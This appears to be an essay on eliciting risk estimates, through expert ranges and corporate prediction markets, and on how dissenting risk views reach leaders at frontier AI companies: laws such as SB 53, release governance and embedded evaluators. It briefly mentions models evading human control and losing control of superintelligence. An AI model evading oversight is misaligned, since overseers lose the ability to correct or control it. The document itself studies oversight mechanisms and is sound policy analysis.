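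Asking for ranges helps even when the organizer doesn't weight the experts. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their middle estimates was 533, but combining the experts' full ranges of uncertainty gave a middle estimate close to 200. An organizer shouldn't average the ends of the ranges, because that can produce a range none of the experts believes. If one expert is confident that a number is between 0 and 1 and another that it is between 10 and 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6.

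This is good evidence that test questions improve estimates of quantities that someone can later measure, although much of it comes from the method's inventor. It's weaker evidence that they improve estimates of catastrophic risk. An engineer who predicts cracks very well may be no better than anyone else at predicting the loss of a shuttle, and too few shuttles have been lost to check.

### Betting inside companies

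In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. If a share that pays $1 when a product ships on time sells for 70 cents, the traders collectively think there is about a 70% chance that it will. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) studied such markets at Google, Ford and a basic materials company. Employees traded with play money or points, and successful traders could win small prizes or have their names listed.

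The markets' forecasts were more accurate than those of the companies' experts, with squared errors about a quarter lower at Google and Ford but less than a tenth lower at the third company. The Ford comparison covered only six vehicle lines over 13 weeks, so chance could explain its result. At Google and the third company, the "expert forecasts" were ranges and thresholds that someone had chosen when setting up the market, perhaps without much effort.

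Google's markets were too optimistic, especially about deadlines. Shares in on-time completion were overpriced by about 24 percentage points, after allowing for other biases. People working on a project, and their friends, were more likely than other traders to bet on its success. New employees were also unusually optimistic. Prices for good outcomes rose a few points after a good day for Google's stock. Other well-informed employees bet against the optimists, and the bias had largely disappeared by the end of the two and a half years of data.

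When Cowgill and Zitzewitz published the final version of their paper in 2015, they still described optimism as the most notable flaw in Google's prediction markets. That is a warning for anyone who polls technical staff about their own project, because the people who know a system best may also most want it to succeed.

Executives can learn unwelcome news from a market in which employees bet on outcomes. Google had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive for a new project, and its employees had bet heavily that it would fail again. An executive joked at a company meeting, "I am shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company." Google changed its plans and met the hiring goal that quarter.

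Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies that closed or restricted prediction markets at senior managers' request after the markets forecast problems with projects. One of those projects became a well-known debacle. The managers may already have known about the problems and wanted to avoid discouraging staff. But a market isn't a reliable way to pass warnings up if senior managers can have it closed whenever they dislike the forecast.

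### Why nobody can bet on extinction

Prediction markets are a poor way to estimate the chance that AI kills everyone. A share that pays $1 if humanity dies out is worthless, because either the event doesn't happen or nobody is left to collect. Even a trader who put the odds at 50% would have no financial reason to buy one.

Traders could reverse the payments, with an optimist giving a pessimist $100 today and the pessimist repaying a larger sum in ten years if people are still alive. Ignoring interest, the fair repayment is about $111 if the chance of extinction is 10% and $101 if it is 1%. But a difference of one percentage point in the annual interest rate would also change the repayment by about $10. The price would therefore depend as much on interest rates, and on whether traders expected the pessimist to repay, as on the chance of extinction.

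Google's traders also improved because their bets settled every quarter and unskilled traders tended to drop out. Traders in an extinction market would never get that feedback. A company could run markets on events that might come before a catastrophe, such as whether a model will fail a particular safety test by June. Someone would still have to judge how much a failed test raises the odds of disaster, and a private poll seems better for that.

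### Objections to written estimates

**Numbers can seem more precise than they are.** Lovingood may have been right that he couldn't quantify the risk, and the figure Feynman got by persisting may have had no basis. Staff should be free to answer "I don't know", and the page should show how many did. But words can be vague enough to hide a disagreement. One page of a NASA briefing called the lack of a good backup seal "most critical" and, a few lines later, concluded that it was safe to keep flying. A range such as "1 in 50 to 1 in 1,000" conveys the uncertainty and still rules out 1 in 100,000.

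**People can game the result.** Someone who wants a delay can exaggerate the risk, and someone who wants a launch can understate it. One of the two averages is vulnerable to overstated risks, and the other to understated ones.

| Engine estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| All four as given | 1 in 217 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Management says 1 in 10 million | 1 in 217 | 1 in 6,700 |
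| The consultant says 15 in 100 | 1 in 26 | 1 in 1,200 |

A single answer of zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero. The median is harder to manipulate, and an extreme answer is easier to spot when the decision maker can see every estimate and the reasons for it. Test questions also help, because if someone exaggerates on those, their estimate will count for less.

**Estimates can leak or end up in court.** News outlets reported Vale's internal estimate of the risk at Brumadinho within weeks of the dam's collapse. A company's lawyers may reasonably fear a document in which staff put the odds of a disaster at 1 in 50. At a listed company, a forecast that an important project will fail can also be inside information, which may force the company to restrict employees' trading or tell shareholders early. Google avoided running prediction markets on the goals that mattered most to its share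 price, such as advertising revenue.

Restricting who sees the results reduces the risk of a leak, but it doesn't solve the legal problem. Without a poll, the company would still have worried employees, and probably their e-mails, but its leaders would know less about those worries. Lawmakers could protect such polls the way aviation rules limit the use of pilots' confidential reports, although victims of a disaster might then find it harder to prove what a company knew.

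**Anonymity hides expertise.** A turbine specialist's opinion of a turbine should count for more than a programmer's, but a decision maker who sees only numbers can't tell whose estimate is whose. Listing each person's specialty would help in a department of 200, but it would identify everyone in a team of five. An outside organizer who knows the names could instead ask specialists about the parts they understand, give more weight to those who do well on test questions, and ask the person with the highest estimate follow-up questions without telling management who it is.

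## How do dissenting views reach decision makers at AI companies today?

Employees of frontier AI companies have more ways to raise a concern than they had in 2024. California law requires the largest companies to run an anonymous reporting channel, OpenAI has given someone well known for worrying about AI a seat on its nonprofit's board, and outside evaluators have office space at Anthropic. But most of these routes are better suited to reporting a broken rule or a specific danger than to raising a risk estimate that differs from the leaders'.

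Suppose an engineer thinks the company's next model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster within a year of its release, while the company's leaders think the chance is 0.1%. Nobody has broken a law or lied. The disagreement resembles the one at NASA before the Challenger accident, so a good test of each route for dissent is whether the engineer's estimate would reach the decision makers.

### The "right to warn"

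In early 2024 OpenAI's exit agreements restricted how departing employees could criticize the company, and anyone who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. TechRepublic reported that Sam Altman wrote on May 18 that he was "embarrassed" by that possibility and that OpenAI would change the agreement.

Less than three weeks later, 13 current and former employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have little obligation to share it. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks were not yet regulated. Confidentiality agreements left employees free to complain only to the companies that might be failing to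 address the problem.

The signers made four requests, which companies and lawmakers have met only in part.

| What the signers asked of companies | What has changed |
|---|---|
| Don't ban criticism about risk or punish it by withholding earned shares | OpenAI said it would change its exit agreement. California bars contracts that stop certain employees from warning officials or managers |
| Let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body | California requires an anonymous internal channel at the largest developers, whose directors must see the reports |
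| Support open criticism, including in public, while protecting trade secrets | Some Anthropic researchers publicly backed Jacob Coxon's warning and kept their jobs, but California's AI law gives them no explicit right to do so |
| Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes fail | California's AI law doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure |

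All four signers of the 2024 letter who worked at OpenAI at the time signed anonymously. Of the first 1,134 signers of the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development, 867 gave their names, according to akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a saved copy of the public list. This difference doesn't show whether employees have become less afraid, because companies' leaders supported the 2026 letter, while the 2024 signers were criticizing their employers.

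William Saunders, who signed the 2024 letter after leaving OpenAI, wanted something stronger than better internal channels. He told a Senate committee that he had resigned because he "lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions about AGI" (Saunders, 2024). He favored an independent oversight organization and a requirement that companies share the results of safety tests. Someone with that view might still think the wrong people were making the decision, even if they could speak freely at work.

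### Who decides on a release

The largest developers have to publish a safety framework that includes how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model. Under the framework OpenAI published in April 2025, a group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee can review the decision. Under Anthropic's policy that year, since rewritten, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made the decision and had to inform the board. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, plans for handling dangerous capabilities went to internal councils.

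Arrangements like these put advisers or a written assessment between an engineer and the person who decides. Like a vote on whether to launch, a recommendation to release a model leaves out the advisers' own estimates and reasons unless someone writes them down.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has become more independent of management. When the board set it up in May 2024, chief executive Sam Altman was one of the four directors leading it (OpenAI, 2024), so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. He left that September, as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. It has final authority over the release of new models, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026).

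Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he is a full member of its nonprofit board but only a non-voting observer on the company's board, whereas Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards. In his government job, he will stay out of all model evaluations and anything related to OpenAI.

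Axios reported that Christiano expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if companies build it without better alignment, and that he said most people could then die. According to Jordan News, he also thinks the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. The Foundation presented his independence as an advantage and wrote that its governance is stronger "with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

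His appointment brings a dissenting view directly to the people who oversee releases, without managers to soften it. But the view is his own, and he left OpenAI's staff in 2021. The engineer's 2% would reach him only if someone included it in the committee's papers or he asked for it. He would then probably take it seriously, unlike many of the executives in earlier disasters.

### Sixteen employees and one question

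Anthropic has asked employees for their views instead of waiting for them to complain. For a risk report in February 2026, it surveyed them about whether Claude Opus 4.6, then a new model, could automate AI research, which might speed up AI development faster than people could make it safe. The model had done so well on most of the company's autonomy tests that they were no longer much use, so Anthropic relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees.

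*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examines the employee survey. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%.

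Five of the 16 participants first gave some other answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. In a summary of its original review, METR (2026) said Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

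METR thought Anthropic should have reported that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. It expected Anthropic to correct the report. One doubtful answer out of 16 may not matter much, but readers of the original report would not have known about it.

The wide lowest category is a more serious problem. All 16 employees could have ticked "Unlikely" whether they thought the chance was 1% or 40%. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people write any percentage.

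Following up only on the alarming answers also corrects mistakes in only one direction. Suppose four employees misread the question, and two answered too high and two too low. Contacting only the people with high answers would correct the first two mistakes and miss the others. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard to change an answer, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

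The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Respondents were told that the survey was a main input for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that employees could accurately judge a model's effect on their work, because of its own experiments with software developers. It wanted a larger sample and more information about how long each person had used the model. Anthropic could probably have asked more than 16 people, since 132 of its engineers and researchers answered a separate survey about how they used Claude, although fewer may have had enough experience with a new model.

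Despite these criticisms, METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this largely on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of such automation. It objected to Anthropic's reasoning as well as to the survey. An AI system that ran all the experiments while people chose the research direction could speed up progress dangerously without replacing every researcher.

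The engineer could not have reported the 2% estimate in the survey, because Anthropic asked about ability, not the chance of disaster. Even if Anthropic had asked about disaster with the same answer choices, the engineer would have ticked the same box as the leaders, who thought the chance was 0.1%.

### What California law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It gives special protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). These include harm from a catastrophe, injuries caused by a model that has escaped control, and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) if the theft causes injury or loss of property.

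A company may not use a contract to silence covered employees or punish them for reporting activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The same protection covers reports of violations of the act.

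Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. To use it, covered employees need only believe in good faith that their report shows such a danger or violation. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except that no report goes to anyone accused in it.

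These rules deal with several problems that engineers had at NASA. A vice president who dislikes a report can't legally keep it from the board, and the person who made it finds out whether anyone is investigating. But a company could release a model the week after receiving a warning about it, and the directors might not see the warning for almost three months.

The engineer with the 2% estimate might not be a covered employee under SB 53, and it is not clear that Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, would have been one either. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the definition could cover much of a company's staff or only part of its safety team, and that a court may have to decide. The institute thinks most people whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered. Contractors generally are not, although companies often hire them to test models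 for dangers.

The act also covers only certain kinds of danger. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control. The institute points out that a cyberattack directed by a person would not count, however large.

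The act sets a minimum size for the harm but no minimum probability. A model that would almost certainly kill 40 people falls below the threshold. One with a 1% chance of killing 10,000 might be above it, though a company could argue that 1% is not "material" or that the danger is not "specific". An engineer who is only arguing that the probability is 2% rather than 0.1% would find it hard to know in advance whether the law protects them.

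Another gap arises because employees need only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. If an employee sincerely reports a weakly supported hunch and the company works out who sent it, the employee may have no claim under the act's main protection. The institute thinks companies could often identify the sender, especially if few people may use the channel, and the act does not explicitly forbid them from trying.

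An employee who does qualify has a strong position in court. Once the employee shows that the report more likely than not contributed to a dismissal, the company has to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A judge can also order temporary relief before the case ends. The fines are less of a deterrent, since the maximum for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for breaking some of the act's other rules.

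A private risk estimate could become evidence of a violation under the act, which bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and lets any employee report a violation to the authorities. If a company publicly called a risk "very low" after most of its own specialists had put it at 10%, an employee might reasonably report the statement as misleading. The engineer's case is weaker, because a company can defend a statement that was reasonable under the circumstances and made in good faith. Leaders who sincerely believed the risk was 0.1% would probably meet that standard, especially if most of their specialists agreed.

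It is also unclear what the authorities would do with a good warning. The institute notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act when nobody has broken the law. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives companies' summaries of their risk assessments but has no clear power to make the companies change course. Starting in 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymized information about employees' reports each year, which should at least show whether anyone uses the system.

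### Laws elsewhere

New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's in ways that would help the engineer. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it protects contractors as well as employees, and it covers dangers to public health and safety that don't involve a violation, including significant harm to even one person. The engineer would still have to show that a 2% chance was a substantial and specific danger, but wouldn't have to show that more than 50 people were at risk.

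New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require AI companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Incident reports cover what has already happened, so they can't convey disagreement about what might happen next.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, was the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own procedures could pass it even if its engineers' and executives' risk estimates differed by a factor of twenty. The auditor would notice the gap by also comparing the staff's estimates with the company's published assessment.

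The EU's AI Act extends existing whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the act. Unlike California's AI law, these rules also protect some relatives of whistleblowers. The institute thinks this matters in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. But because the protection depends on a breach, a European employee who thinks a legal product is too dangerous has the same difficulty as the signers of the 2024 letter.

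The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would go somewhat further. As introduced, it would also protect employees who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company had broken no law. That would cover some disagreements about lawful conduct, but the engineer would again have to prove that the danger was substantial.

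### Auditors and resident evaluators

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

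The accord originally had no deadlines, but in December its signers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to some, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The companies have not agreed on a deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

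None of these dated commitments gives an individual employee a way to raise a concern. The new safety teams could collect estimates from staff, and the board committees could ask to see them, but a company could meet every deadline without doing either. OpenAI and Anthropic already had safety teams, so the commitment to form one may change more at some of the other companies.

Dario Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside frontier companies is better suited to picking up lawful disagreement. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. He committed Anthropic to the idea in September 2026 and later included it in his outline for federal legislation. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress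 to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals have been received coldly outside Anthropic.

In October, Anthropic began giving a team from METR employee-like access, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

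An employee talking to one of these evaluators doesn't have to allege a violation or show that a danger is substantial. The engineer could give an estimate of 2% and explain why. The evaluator could then ask ten colleagues for their estimates, using private polling methods that researchers have tested elsewhere, and publish the range. This makes the evaluators the most promising current route for dissenting estimates, although collecting them is not a stated part of the evaluators' job.

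The independence of outside reviewers is still developing. When METR reviewed the staff survey in the spring, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the entire review, though it did not remove anything. Under the October arrangement, Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require METR to remove information in narrow categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

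METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways, so readers had to trust METR's judgment on points where experts might disagree. The removals are less of an obstacle for Anthropic's own leaders, who can presumably see everything that METR saw.

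Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture brings far more money and staff than a nonprofit could, but its large investment in the partnership gives it a reason to keep Anthropic happy. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what resident evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for them.

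A small team of evaluators could discover a common worry by talking to randomly chosen employees. If 5% of a company's staff think a model is much more dangerous than its leaders do, evaluators who talk to 60 employees have a 95% chance of meeting at least one of them. But if only one specialist out of 2,000 employees has noticed a problem, the chance of meeting that person is 3%. To learn of a worry that rare, the evaluators would have to know which specialist to ask, or the specialist would have to come to them.
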